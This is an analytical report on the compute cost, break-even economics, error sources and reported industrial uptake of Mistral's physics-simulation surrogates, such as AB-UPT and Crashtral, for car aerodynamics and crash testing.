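Solver times are hard to compare because they depend on how many processor cores share the work. Core-hours avoid this problem:

| Simulations | Method | Basis | Core-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | Hybrid RANS-LES | 40 hours on 1,536 cores | 61,440 |
| DrivAerNet++ | RANS | 3 million for 8,000 cars | 375 |
| Crashtral's data | Crash FEA | 12 million for 55,049 crashes | 218 |

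Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues (2024) report the DrivAerML figure in *DrivAerML*. They ran the simulations on Amazon's cloud with the open-source solver OpenFOAM. Their automated software built each mesh of about 160 million cells in less than an hour, so meshing added little to the total time. *DrivAerNet++* (2024) gives the total for the RANS collection. One DrivAerML run needed about 160 times as much computing as one of those RANS runs.

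Alkin and colleagues estimated that a DrivAerML run costs about $2,000, based on Amazon's public price of $3 per hour for a 96-core machine. The whole dataset would therefore cost about $1 million. At the same hourly rate, a RANS run from DrivAerNet++ costs about $12, a Crashtral crash simulation about $7, and all of Crashtral's data about $375,000.

DEVELOP3D reports that a full-vehicle frontal crash at 56 km/h typically takes 10 to 12 hours to simulate. Crashtral's average run would take about that long on 20 cores.

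Mistral describes a much larger job when it explains why carmakers need Crashtral. It puts a full-vehicle run at hours on hundreds or thousands of cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models. The difference comes mostly from the mesh. Halving the width L of the elements in a sheet-metal mesh gives four times as many elements and also halves the longest stable time step, so:

cost ∝ (1 / L²) × (1 / L) = 1 / L³

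A mesh with ten times as many nodes has elements about 3.2 times narrower and takes about 32 times as much computing time to simulate. At that rate, increasing Crashtral's average run from 2 million to 20 million nodes would take roughly 7,000 core-hours, or 14 hours on 500 cores. Mistral's description is therefore plausible for industrial meshes, but the simulations it used for training needed far less computing time. If the work divided perfectly across 500 cores, one of those would finish in under half an hour.

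Alkin and colleagues give prediction times for SHIFT-SUV and SHIFT-Wing but no solver time per run. Luminary's solver was written for GPUs, so applying the DrivAerML figure to these datasets would probably overstate the speed-up.

### Waiting time and total computing

A surrogate can reduce the time an engineer waits for an answer without reducing the total amount of computing.

Suppose a team has 1,536 cores and no existing simulations. It can run the solver on its first car in 40 hours. To build a surrogate like the one for DrivAerML, it would first need 484 simulations for training, validation and testing. Run one after another, these would take 19,360 hours, or more than two years. Renting 58 times as many cores would cut this to two weeks, but the team would pay the same amount because it would use the same number of core-hours.

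Training the network adds little to the cost of the hundreds of simulations it learns from. AB-UPT took less than 10 hours on one H100 for DrivAerML, 13.5 hours for the SUVs (22.3 for the larger network) and 12.5 or 25 hours for each wing network. Transolver trained faster on the wings, in 4.7 hours, but the saving is small compared with the cost of the simulations.

Once the network is trained, the next car takes seconds or minutes instead of two days, so a designer can change a shape and see the effect in the same meeting. That speed may be worthwhile even if the project uses more computing overall. The team still has to wait for a conventional run if it wants to verify the final design.

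### The break-even rule

The total cost is easy to write down. Let c be the cost of one solver run, n the number of new simulations needed to build the surrogate, V the number of later solver runs to verify its predictions, T the cost of training and i the cost of one prediction. Evaluating N designs costs:

solver only: N c

surrogate: n c + V c + T + N i

The surrogate saves computing when the second total is smaller than the first. Solving for N gives:

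N > (n + V + T/c) / (1 − i/c)

For most of Mistral's models, a prediction costs so much less than a solver run that the denominator is practically 1:

N > n + V + T/c

The approximation is less accurate for slower surrogates. TRACE, the model that tracks individual grains, is only about ten times faster than its solver. If each run also costs a tenth as much as the solver's, the break-even point is 11 percent higher than the approximation gives.

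The worked example is SHIFT-Wing at Mach 0.85. Its cost per solver run is unpublished, so we assume $12, the same as for the RANS cars. At an assumed $3 per H100 hour, 25 hours of training costs $75, or about six solver runs. We also assume that the team verifies 20 designs. The last column adds the 112 simulations that Alkin and colleagues kept for validation and testing, since a company starting from nothing would have to pay for those too.

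| Situation | n (training only) | V | T/c | Break-even N | With held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 448 | 20 | 6 | 474 | 586 |
| Small training set | 56 | 20 | 6 | 82 | 194 |
| Company already holds the runs | 0 | 20 | 6 | 26 | 26 |

The small training set looks much more attractive, but the published evidence for it covers only lift. A team could also save money by using fewer than 112 held-out simulations, but it would then know less about the network's errors.

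N is the number of combinations of shape and flight condition. A team studying 60 wings at ten angles of attack each has 600 cases, which is past the break-even point for the full training set. A carmaker that tests each shape at one speed needs ten times as many shapes to reach the same number of cases.

A project that only just passes the break-even point saves little. The overall saving is the solver-only total divided by the total with the network, or roughly N / (n + V + T/c). With a denominator of 586, the saving is a factor of 1.7 for 1,000 cases and 8.5 for 5,000. A network can therefore predict thousands of times faster than the solver runs and still reduce the project's total by less than a factor of ten.

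The rule also assumes that the team would otherwise have simulated all N designs. Few teams would pay $10 million to simulate 5,000 cars with a solver as expensive as DrivAerML's. Most would simulate perhaps 50 and choose the best. For these teams, the surrogate increases the computing bill but lets them search more designs, which is useful provided that the network stays accurate for unusual ones.

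Existing data affect the break-even point most. BMW has more than a petabyte of past crash simulations, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. For such a company, n can be close to zero if it stored the full fields and knows which solver settings produced them. Pretraining by another company also lowers n. Crashtral's pretraining reduced the number of simulations needed for an unfamiliar truck from 108 to 44, which lowers a customer's break-even point by 64 designs if fine-tuning costs no more than training from scratch. Mistral has already paid for the pretraining simulations and will have to recover that cost across its customers.

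### Replacing expensive simulations with cheap ones

A company that needs hybrid RANS-LES accuracy may be able to reduce n by pretraining its network on RANS simulations. *NeuralCFD*, the first version of the AB-UPT paper by Alkin and colleagues, tested this with the earlier network GP-UPT. After pretraining on 4,000 RANS simulations, GP-UPT was fine-tuned on hybrid ones and needed less than half as many of them as a network trained from scratch to reach the same accuracy.

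Pretraining on RANS runs saves a lot of compute because each run takes far less than a hybrid simulation. At 375 core-hours each, 4,000 RANS runs take 1.5 million core-hours, as much as about 24 hybrid runs from DrivAerML. If a network trained from scratch needs 400 hybrid simulations and pretraining cuts this to 200, generating the training data takes as much compute as 224 hybrid runs instead of 400, which saves almost 11 million core-hours. The saving is larger if the RANS runs already exist, as they do in public collections.

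RANS can be a useful starting point even though it predicts separated flow badly. Much of the air around a car stays attached, where RANS and the high-fidelity method give similar results, so the network mainly has to learn the differences in the wake. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the benefit depends on how closely the cars in the two datasets resemble each other. Nerrise and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on a different car dataset often did no better than training from scratch. A company should therefore try the method on a few dozen high-fidelity runs before budgeting for a saving of half.

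### Are the solver baselines too weak?

Every speed-up depends on the solver used for comparison. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a conventional method for solving equations related to fluids. Researchers claimed to beat the conventional method in 76 of the papers, but McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76, or 79 percent, used a weak baseline.

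They apply two rules. The first is to compare the network and the solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver can also run faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer, so timing a very accurate solver against a less accurate network is unfair. The second is to compare the network with a solver that is efficient for the problem at hand.

McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger solvers to repeat the comparisons from ten papers. In nine cases the stronger solver was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the neural network. In one of these cases, the original paper reported a network 24 times faster than a solver with 100 grid points. McGreivy and Hakim used a higher-order method that needed only 13 cells, and the network was no longer faster.

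Johannes Brandstetter is the first author of one of the 60 papers. McGreivy and Hakim found that its comparison met the first rule but not the second. The paper predates Emmi AI and, like most of the ten whose comparisons they repeated, covers much simpler problems than the airflow around a car. Solvers for such problems can be very efficient, and it would be unreasonable to expect a hundredfold improvement for turbulent flow around a complete vehicle. Both rules still apply to Mistral's models, but they affect them in different ways.

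#### More efficient solvers

DrivAerML's 40-hour figure is for OpenFOAM running on CPUs in double precision. *Fluid Intelligence* acknowledges that GPU solvers are typically about ten times faster, so a speed-up calculated from the 40 hours would overstate the gain for a company that already has one.

If the solver became cheaper, the break-even point would hardly move, because the training simulations would become cheaper too. Only T/c, the cost of training relative to one solver run, would grow. For DrivAerML, training costs about $30 at $3 per GPU-hour, which is less than 2 percent of the cost of a solver run. With a solver ten times cheaper, it would still be less than a fifth.

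#### Less accurate solvers

Comparing the model and the solver at equal accuracy is a harder test. AB-UPT's surface pressure error on DrivAerML is about 4 percent, measured against the solver's own results, so the solver's error is zero by definition. A fair comparison would use the simulation that needs the least compute to come within 4 percent of the full one.

A coarser mesh reduces the computation a simulation needs. Doubling the width of every cell leaves an eighth as many cells and allows time steps twice as long, so the run needs about a sixteenth of the computation. Ashton and colleagues did not test other mesh sizes for DrivAerML because they wanted to follow current industrial practice. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how much accuracy a coarser mesh would lose. For SHIFT-SUV, Luminary's engineers chose a mesh of only 45 million cells as an acceptable compromise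 after a refinement study.

Another way to shorten a simulation is to stop it earlier. The DrivAerML simulations ran until the statistical uncertainty in the average drag coefficient fell to ±0.0015. This uncertainty falls roughly as the inverse square root of the averaging time, so an engineer who accepts ±0.003 would need only about a quarter of that time, after the initial period that is discarded.

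Switching to RANS saves much more, but Alkin and colleagues consider a comparison with RANS difficult because it cannot reproduce some of the flow, such as strong separation. That objection is fair for the wake, but a comparison of drag alone would still be informative. A carmaker that already relies on RANS early in a project wants to know whether the surrogate is better than RANS.

Cheaper approximations can move the break-even point a long way. Suppose a coarse simulation with cost c′ is as accurate as the surrogate, but the team trains the surrogate on full simulations with cost c. The rule becomes:

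N > (c / c′) × (n + V + T/c)

Counting the 484 DrivAerML simulations and 20 verification runs, the break-even point is about 500 designs. It rises to about 8,000 if the alternative is a coarse solver that needs one-sixteenth of the compute. The team could bring it back to about 500 by training on coarse simulations, but the network's error would then be added to the coarse mesh's error.

Crashtral's predictions on large meshes should also be compared with coarser simulations. An engineer with a 20-million-node vehicle model could prepare a 2-million-node version for early design work and simulate it with about a thirtieth of the computation. The comparison should measure the errors of both the coarse simulation and the fine-tuned network against the full model.

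For a single prediction, neither rule removes the surrogate's advantage. At the speed measured on the SUVs, AB-UPT would predict a full DrivAerML mesh in under two minutes, for about ten cents of GPU time. Even if a GPU solver and a coarser mesh together made the simulation 160 times cheaper, it would still cost about $12. The criticism matters more for the total cost, because McGreivy and Hakim insist that a surrogate has to reduce that total, including data and training. By that standard, a company that needs answers for only 50 cars and has no past simulations should keep using its solver.

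## Checking predictions against solvers and experiments

A few solver runs at the end of a project show how far a network's predictions depart from the solver's results. The solver's results also depart from reality. For any quantity, such as drag, the total error has two parts:

prediction − reality = (prediction − solver) + (solver − reality)

The first bracket is the surrogate error and the second is the solver error. Suppose a car has a drag coefficient of 0.300 in a perfect measurement, and two networks have learned from the same solver:

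| Source | Drag coefficient | Difference from solver | Difference from reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 0.310 | – | +0.010 |
| Network A | 0.314 | +0.004 | +0.014 |
| Network B | 0.306 | −0.004 | +0.006 |

Networks A and B are equally accurate when compared with the solver, but A is more than twice as far from reality as B. The network's error and the solver's error add up for A and partly cancel for B. An engineer who has only simulations can't tell whether the errors add up or cancel.

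The network's error cancels the solver's only by chance, because the network is trained to match the solver's answers, including their mistakes. If the solver is always 0.010 too high and the network's errors scatter around zero with a typical size of 0.004, the typical total error over many cars is √(0.010² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.0108. Halving the network's error would reduce the total only to 0.0102.

A constant solver error matters little when an engineer only wants to rank designs, since it shifts every car's result by the same amount. But an error that varies with the car's shape can reverse a ranking, for example when the solver is more accurate for a sloping rear than an upright one.

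Ashton and colleagues include both errors in their theory of how CFD surrogates improve with more data. They use illustrative field errors of 5 percent for RANS and 3 percent for large-eddy simulation, and note that the real errors vary from case to case.

### How far the solvers are from physical tests

SHIFT-SUV's simulations of sport utility vehicles have some experimental support. FKFS, an automotive research institute in Stuttgart, had measured a quarter-scale model of the AeroSUV in its wind tunnel. Luminary's engineers compared the quarter-scale simulations with those measurements to check their set-up. Alkin and colleagues describe this check but give no figure for how closely the two agreed.

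They also trained AB-UPT only on the full-scale cars, for which the engineers adjusted the simulation settings. The listed air speeds are 30 metres per second for the full-scale cars and 50 for the quarter-scale ones, which gives the full-scale cars a Reynolds number 2.4 times as high. This difference can change where the air separates from the car, so good agreement at quarter scale would be only indirect evidence that the simulations AB-UPT learned from are accurate.

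The solver error is probably larger for networks trained on RANS data, at least where much of the flow separates, as it does in the wakes of the cars in DrivAerNet++. SHIFT-Wing limits this error by using small angles of attack, where less of the flow separates. Researchers have tested the original aircraft, NASA's Common Research Model, thoroughly in wind tunnels, but Alkin and colleagues compare AB-UPT's predicted forces on the modified versions only with the solver's.

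Elrefaie provides much more specific evidence for crashes. *CarCrashNet* (May 2026) compares simulations of a Toyota Yaris with two physical tests by NHTSA, in which the car hit a rigid wall at about 56 km/h. It also compares OpenRadioss, the open-source solver behind Crashtral's training data, with LS-DYNA, the commercial solver that most of the industry uses.

| Quantity | Physical tests | LS-DYNA, coarse mesh | OpenRadioss, coarse mesh | OpenRadioss, detailed mesh |
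|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak force on the wall (kN) | about 550 | 588 | 655 | 630 |
| Duration of the force (ms) | about 100 | 78 | 68 | 80 |
| Peak internal energy (kJ) | – | 142.7 | 153.3 | 143.4 |
| Final energy error (%) | – | −2.8 | 10.2 | −1.0 |

Internal energy is mostly the energy the structure absorbs as it deforms. The last row shows how much energy the calculation wrongly creates or loses.

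Even with the detailed mesh, OpenRadioss predicts a peak force about 15 percent too high and a duration about 20 percent too short. The two errors are related because the wall has to remove the same momentum from the car in every case, so a shorter impact requires a larger average force. The reference values are rounded, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but LS-DYNA errs in the same directions. On the coarse mesh, the two solvers' peak forces differ by 11 percent.

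Elrefaie also varied the solver's time step. With the longest step, about a microsecond, OpenRadioss came closest to LS-DYNA's peak force, at 9.5 percent above it, but its internal energy was 27 percent too high, compared with 6 to 10 percent at the other settings. An engineer who checked only the peak force would therefore have chosen the setting with the largest energy error.

These results matter for Crashtral because, as Razzaq reports, Mistral used the same solver, public vehicle models and the same type of impact. They do not directly validate Mistral's simulations, since meshes and settings can differ. For familiar vehicles, Crashtral's error in the occupant load criterion was about 2 percent of a typical value, while the peak force from OpenRadioss differed from the measured value by about 15 percent. The quantities are different, but the gap suggests that the solver may now be the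 larger source of error for those vehicles. For an unseen vehicle, Crashtral's error is far too large for this to be true.

Occupant safety depends on details that this validation covers less well. Elrefaie considers OpenRadioss suitable for overall force, energy and deformation, but finds that local accelerations and contact depend more on the choice of solver. Future work should test how far parts push into the cabin, what accelerometers record and what occupants experience.

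### What remains hard for AI in CFD

Training on measurements instead of simulations would remove the solver error, but Ashton and colleagues explain why this is difficult. A simulation gives a value at every point, whereas a physical test gives values only where someone has placed a sensor or pointed a camera. Some areas, such as the underside of a car, are hard to see. In a wind tunnel, the walls and the supports that hold the model introduce errors. On a road or in flight, wind and speed vary, so two tests under apparently identical conditions give different results.

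Ashton and colleagues warn that training a network on both DrivAerML and DrivAerNet++ may not improve its predictions for DrivAer cars, because the two datasets come from such different simulation set-ups.

Most surrogates also learn only from steady or time-averaged flows. Storing thousands of snapshots of several gigabytes each from a large-eddy simulation is impractical, so engineers usually keep only averages. Ashton and colleagues consider the discarded information the best route to a general-purpose model, because one simulation could supply many training examples. They estimate these costs:

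| Training data | Simulations | Cost of simulations | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANS | 325,000 | $1.4 million | $31,000 |
| Large-eddy simulation, averages only | 1 million | $51.8 million | $710,000 |
| Large-eddy simulation with snapshots | 200,000 | $10.3 million | $397,000 |

The estimates could easily be too low. They work out to about $52 per large-eddy simulation on 500 million cells, which assumes an efficient GPU solver. A DrivAerML run cost about $2,000 on a mesh a third of that size. At that price, the 200,000 simulations in the last row would cost $400 million.

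The number of simulations needed is uncertain too, because Ashton and colleagues took the rate of improvement from Poseidon, an earlier network for physical equations. At that rate, the error is proportional to N^−0.43, where N is the number of simulations, so halving the error takes five times as many. They estimate that a model covering most uses of CFD with a field error of about 1 percent would need 2 million simulations, costing $104 million, and another $295 million for training.

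### Recognising an unfamiliar design

Without such a general model, engineers need to know when a new design lies outside what their network has learned. A solver can fail visibly, for instance when its imbalances never shrink, but a neural network returns a complete, plausible-looking field for any shape. Engineers can use several checks to spot unreliable predictions.

#### Distance from the training cases

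The simplest check measures how much a design differs from its nearest neighbour in the training set. If z_j is the new design's value for dimension j, z_ij is the value for training case i, and s_j is the typical spread of that dimension, the distance is:

d = minᵢ √( Σⱼ ((z_j − z_ij) / s_j)² )

This is better than checking whether each dimension is within range. SHIFT-SUV varies ten dimensions. If designs fill their ranges evenly, only 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, lie in the middle 80 percent of all ten. The other 89 percent are near the edge of at least one range, and many combinations of dimensions have no close neighbour.

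The distance can fail to flag a design that behaves unusually if its dimensions are ordinary. AB-UPT's largest lift errors were on estate cars with rare lift values, and those cars may not have been extreme in any of their ten dimensions.

#### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random parameters and train on the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and to differ elsewhere. Suppose five networks predict a drag of 411, 414, 413, 416 and 412 newtons for one car, and 395, 441, 418, 380 and 432 newtons for another. The average is 413 newtons for both cars, but the standard deviation is about 2 newtons for the first and 25 for the second, so the second car needs a solver run.

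Training five AB-UPT networks for the sport utility vehicles would take 68 GPU-hours, or about $200 at $3 per GPU-hour. Comparing their predictions can miss errors because all five networks share the same data and architecture and can agree on a wrong answer. The comparison also cannot reveal solver error, which all five learn from the training data.

#### Residuals of the governing equations

A residual is the imbalance that results when software inserts a predicted field into the governing equations. In airflow around a car, an unusually large difference between the air entering and leaving a small region means the prediction is physically wrong. This check needs no training data or second network.

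AB-UPT's outputs allow only part of the residual check, because the network predicts neither the effect of turbulence, which is needed to check the momentum balance, nor air density, which matters at high speed. A small residual also doesn't prove that a prediction is right. For example, a prediction of uniform airflow around a car would conserve mass perfectly but still be wrong, because a car disturbs the air.

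Crash engineers do a similar check by comparing the energy before and after an impact. In the Yaris simulations, the coarse mesh had a 10 percent energy error, a warning sign that an engineer could have seen without a physical test.

#### Intervals with a known success rate

Ito and colleagues use another method, conformal prediction, in their surrogate for pedestrian leg injuries. It turns past errors into an interval around each new prediction. With 99 simulations held out from training, software sorts the network's absolute errors and takes the 90th smallest, q. The interval is the prediction plus or minus q, and it contains the solver's value for at least 90 percent of new designs.

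The guarantee holds on average, and only if the new designs come from the same population as those 99 simulations. It can fail for unfamiliar designs, which are the ones an engineer worries about.

#### What Mistral's models provide

Alkin and colleagues present none of these checks for AB-UPT in their report on cars and aircraft. They trained most of their networks five times, which would be enough for an ensemble, but they report only the median errors. Mistral doesn't offer a warning for unfamiliar inputs in its customer post of May 2026, or list one among Crashtral's highlights. A customer should ask for such a check or build one. An ensemble is probably the easiest to add, since it requires no change to the network.

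### Why an optimiser finds the errors

An optimiser is a program that searches for the design with the best predicted result. If it searches for low drag, it favours both designs that have low drag and designs whose drag the network underestimates. The more designs it compares, the more likely it is to find one whose drag the network greatly underestimates.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate if the designs' true drag and the network's errors both follow bell curves and are independent. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true drag and σ that of the errors. The best of 1,000 designs then has a predicted drag about 3.2 √(τ² + σ²) below the average. Only a share of that improvement is real:

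real share = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With an error σ of 1 percent, the results are:

| True spread of the designs (τ) | Predicted improvement | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10.2% | 9.2% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 0.3% | 3.4% | 0.3% |

The network's average error on a test set is 1 percent in every row. It is therefore useful early in a project, when designs differ widely, but almost useless for choosing between nearly finished ones.

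Real optimisers can do worse than this because they don't pick from a fixed list. They change a design step by step to improve the prediction, which can take them away from the training data to where the errors are largest. Ito and colleagues combine their surrogate with an evolutionary search of this kind. The designs it selects are not a random sample, so the success rate of the conformal intervals is not guaranteed for them.

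One remedy is to penalise uncertainty by minimising the predicted drag plus, say, twice the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions. The optimiser then chooses a design with an uncertain prediction only if its predicted drag is much lower. Another remedy is to run the solver on the best designs after each round, add the results to the training data and search again. Both remedies reduce the surrogate error, but the search can still exploit errors in the solver, such as a wake that RANS predicts to be smaller than it is.

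### Screening, rerunning and testing

Mistral proposes that engineers use Crashtral to explore many design variants early on, then run high-fidelity simulations and physical tests on the most promising ones. It calls physical crash tests "the final reference". This division of work is sensible, and other researchers recommend a similar one. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* concludes that its networks are fast enough for exploring designs but do not yet match the accuracy of finite element simulations.

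A carmaker might apply the workflow to 1,000 variants of a front end as follows:

1. The team predicts the moment of greatest crush for every variant with a fine-tuned Crashtral. At 9 seconds each, this takes 2.5 hours on one GPU.
2. It reruns the best 20 in a conventional solver. This removes the surrogate error for those 20 and shows how large it was.
3. It builds prototypes of one or two designs and crashes them, which reveals the solver error.

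The second step should cover every design that could plausibly be the best. If prediction errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 percent, the error in the difference between two predictions has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percent. The team should then rerun every design within two standard deviations, or about 2.8 percent, of the design with the best prediction, however many there are.

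Rerunning only the top-ranked designs in the solver can't reveal good designs that the network wrongly rejected. Rerunning a few randomly chosen rejects as well helps find them and shows whether the network's errors differ between the designs it ranks highly and the rest. Mistral does not mention such a sample.

Physical tests are by far the most expensive step. According to Elrefaie, Toyota said in 2010 that it ran more than 1,600 vehicle crash tests a year, each costing about $30,000 and taking 11 working days to plan and carry out. If an industrial simulation takes 7,000 core-hours, rerunning it 20 times costs about $4,400 at cloud prices, excluding software licences. A single failed prototype costs several times as much, so skipping the reruns to save money would make little sense.

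In its customer post, Mistral describes a more automated version in which engineers "define the intent and verify outcomes" and its software does the work in between. The engineers then have to notice problems in results they did not produce, so warnings about unfamiliar designs become more important.

### Simulation as evidence for approval

Manufacturers also have to convince an authority that a vehicle is safe, and they already use simulations to help do this. Elrefaie cites a 2026 BMW report on "hybrid homologation", a form of vehicle approval in which officially recognised simulations can replace selected physical crash tests. BMW says the safety standard stays the same.

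This example concerns simulations in general and doesn't show that a learned surrogate would qualify. Recognition of a solver would not automatically extend to a network trained on its results, because the network adds its own error. A manufacturer would have to show how large that error is for the vehicle in question and how well the solver matches physical tests. Fine-tuning changes the network's predictions, so each new version would need new evidence.

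The researchers at Turkish Aerospace Industries mentioned earlier would not rely on surrogates alone for certification. This is one team's judgement, not a regulator's rule, but it fits Mistral's position that solvers are still needed for verification. In its May post, Mistral mentions certification only as one of the constraints made more burdensome by slow simulation, and claims no approval for its models.

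### The benchmarks planned with NVIDIA

Better public tests would make many of these errors easier to judge. On 21 October 2026, Mistral announced that it and NVIDIA would develop public benchmarks and open datasets for physics models. They also plan to test AI agents that operate engineering software, measuring whether the agents complete multi-step tasks correctly, how long they take and how much computing they use.

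The announcement did not name a dataset or give a release date. When Mistral presented Crashtral six weeks later, it still relied on its own evaluations as evidence of the model's accuracy.

Both companies develop models that such a benchmark would rank, including AB-UPT and NVIDIA's GeoTransolver. The results would be more convincing if an independent group kept the test cases secret and ran the models itself. A benchmark that contains only simulations similar to the training data would measure the surrogate error under the easiest conditions, so it should also include unfamiliar shapes, as well as designs that have wind tunnel or crash test measurements.

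## Target industries and reported customer use

In its customer post of May 2026, Mistral proposes using Physics AI to design products, design the tools and processes that make them, and monitor equipment in operation. Its published research deals mostly with product design. Mistral also expects AI models to propose product designs, but AB-UPT and Crashtral can only evaluate designs that somebody supplies.

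Designing tools and processes means choosing the shape of a mould or a die (the block that presses sheet metal into a panel), along with settings such as temperature. Mistral wants engineers to optimise the shape and settings together and predict defects before anyone cuts the tool. None of the papers on its research list covers moulding or pressing, though NeuralDEM, the granular flow model, is the closest.

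Mistral proposes digital twins for equipment in operation. A digital twin is a virtual model of a physical asset, such as a turbine or a battery, that tracks the asset's condition using live sensor data. An operator could test a change on the twin without stopping the real machine. Unlike a model used for design, a twin has to keep up with the machine and work from a few sensors. NeuralDEM ran slower than real time on its fluidised bed, so a twin of that bed would fall steadily further behind. The published networks also receive a complete description of the shape or the starting state, which a few sensors wouldn't provide.

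### Five sectors and the evidence for each

Mistral lists 21 workloads in five sectors. The table matches them with the papers on Mistral's research list and with Crashtral.

| Sector | Workload | Published model evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | External aerodynamics | AB-UPT on SHIFT-Wing and Emmi-Wing |
| Aerospace | Structural analysis, thermal management, propulsion, aeroelasticity | None found |
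| Automotive | Vehicle aerodynamics | AB-UPT on DrivAerML, SHIFT-SUV and DrivAerNet++ |
| Automotive | Crashworthiness | Crashtral, full-frontal impacts only |
| Automotive | Battery thermal management, motor design | None found |
| Electronics and semiconductors | Heat in chips and packages, signal and power integrity, data-centre cooling, lithography optics | None found |
| Energy and utilities | Wind and gas turbines, grid equipment, reactor cooling, underground flow | None found |
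| Industrial equipment | Heat exchangers, pumps and compressors, electric motors, tooling | None found |

Only three of the 21 workloads are supported by direct evidence. Two of the listed papers, on granular flow and fusion plasma, cover physics outside the workloads. Mistral may have unpublished results from customer projects, and a missing paper doesn't mean a model would fail. But some of the workloads without direct evidence are further than others from what the networks have learned.

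Data-centre cooling is fairly close to what the published models cover, because it involves turbulent air flowing around solid objects, with heat added. Aeroelasticity is harder because air pressure bends a wing and the bent wing changes the pressure, so an aerodynamic model and a structural model would have to exchange results repeatedly. Lithography optics and signal integrity involve electromagnetic waves, which none of the published models covers.

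For heat in a solid chip, the question is whether a surrogate is worth building. The temperature T obeys

ρc ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) + q

where ρ is the density, c the heat capacity, k the conductivity and q the heat the circuits produce. With a constant k, this equation is linear, and it has no turbulence. A conventional solver therefore needs far less computing than for airflow, which leaves a neural network less time to save.

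### What customers have agreed to

Mistral sells Physics AI as part of a larger product, Mistral for Industrial Engineering, which it launched at its first annual conference in Paris in late May 2026. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) describes the product as a combination of physics models, engineering expertise and robotics. The same platform includes language models, coding agents and tools for training custom models, so a manufacturer can be a Mistral customer without using Physics AI.

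The same caution applies to Mistral's statement that ten industrial leaders chose it in 2026 as their partner for AI in engineering. The announcements for seven companies show how much the content varies:

| Customer | Subject | Physics AI? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Licences for all products, with simulation as one possible use | Possibly | Mostly plans |
| ASML | Part design, surrogate models, control loops | Probably | Early project |
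| ASML | Diagnosing faults in its machines | Not stated | Reported as working |
| BMW | Analysing crash simulations | Not clearly | In development |
| EDF | Nuclear terminology and regulations | No, language models | Fine-tuning under way |
| Safran | Named as a partner | Not stated | No project described |
| Siemens Energy | Named as a partner | Not stated | No project described |
| Stellantis | Testing Crashtral | Yes | Evaluation |
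| Stellantis | In-car assistant, sales and aftersales | No, other products | In development |

The aircraft maker Airbus signed its agreement with Mistral on 28 May 2026. It runs for five years, according to Quartz (2026), and neither side disclosed the price. Airbus (2026) says the agreement gives it access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over which products Mistral develops. It lists AI-driven simulation, for example to optimise aircraft parts, among "several potential areas for collaboration, some of which have already begun". The other areas include writing technical documents, recognising objects from on board an aircraft and defence work. Airbus doesn't say which areas work has begun in, so its simulation project could be anything from a plan to an early trial.

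ASML, Mistral's largest shareholder, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. Mistral reports that ASML "has started working with us" on the design of high-performance parts, surrogate models and control loops. The stated aim is to show that such AI can create value, which suggests the work is at an early stage.

VentureBeat (2026) reports that an ASML representative at the summit described a solution "120 times faster with a similar accuracy". The context was field engineers diagnosing faults in lithography machines, and nobody described the solution as a physics surrogate. On its current page for manufacturers, *Turn what only your engineers know into a lasting edge*, Mistral credits ASML with finding sub-system errors 70 percent faster. If that means 70 percent less time, the work is about 3.3 times faster, so the two figures must describe different tasks or different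 parts of one task.

Mistral names the aircraft engine maker Safran and the turbine maker Siemens Energy as partners but describes no project with either. Siemens Energy already has another supplier for this kind of work, Siemens. *Speeding up the process of identifying the most promising designs for turbines* (2024), a Siemens case study, describes how Siemens Energy's engineers combine AI with Siemens' simulation software, Simcenter.

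The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* names the French electricity company EDF as a launch customer. But Mistral describes EDF's work as fine-tuning models for nuclear terminology, regulations and safety, which is a task for language models. On the same page, the oil and gas company TotalEnergies describes an aim closer to one of the listed physics workloads, underground reservoirs. Its chief executive says the company aims to develop new tools for analysing geoscience data, so this is also a plan.

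Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, is the clearest case of a customer trying a Physics AI model. Faisal reports that it is testing Crashtral against its own crash data. He adds that Tata Motors is exploring a collaboration and Tata Consultancy Services is evaluating the model for industrial use, but that Crashtral is not yet a production tool. Stellantis first worked with Mistral on other products. In October 2025, Stellantis announced an expanded collaboration centred on sales, aftersales and company-wide use of AI, and Mistral's *Building a more intelligent car* (2026) describes work on language models and an in-car assistant.

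None of these customers has published a measured result for Physics AI, such as its error on their designs or the number of solver runs it avoided. The Next Web noted at the launch that Mistral had not disclosed contract values or the scope of deployment, and that the new tools might run only as pilots alongside the customers' own AI programmes. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* also reported few concrete contracts. Stellantis's test could provide a measured result if the company publishes Crashtral's errors on its vehicles before and after fine-tuning.

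### BMW's crash archive

BMW's project is the best documented, and it is not meant to replace the crash solver. The company runs thousands of crash simulations every week and has accumulated more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results. In BMW's May 2026 press release, *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, Fischer calls this archive a "unique foundation for training an industrial AI model".

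In a fuller account from July, BMW Group (2026) says it aims to analyse simulation data faster and spot patterns earlier. The model could identify where a structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress and which anomalies deserve a closer look. All of these uses involve crashes that a solver has already simulated. BMW describes the AI as a copilot for its engineers and does not mention predicting a crash without the solver.

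BMW calls the planned system a Large Industry Model, meaning an AI model trained on one industry's engineering and simulation data. Mistral says the work involves "multimodal reasoning models", which normally means language models that can also take in images or other data. Tarmac Life's *BMW is teaching AI how cars crash* describes a demonstration of an assistant named Crash Intelligence. An engineer asks a question in ordinary language, and the assistant retrieves the relevant simulations, summarises them and adds context from earlier tests. The article mentions shorter analysis times but gives no figures.

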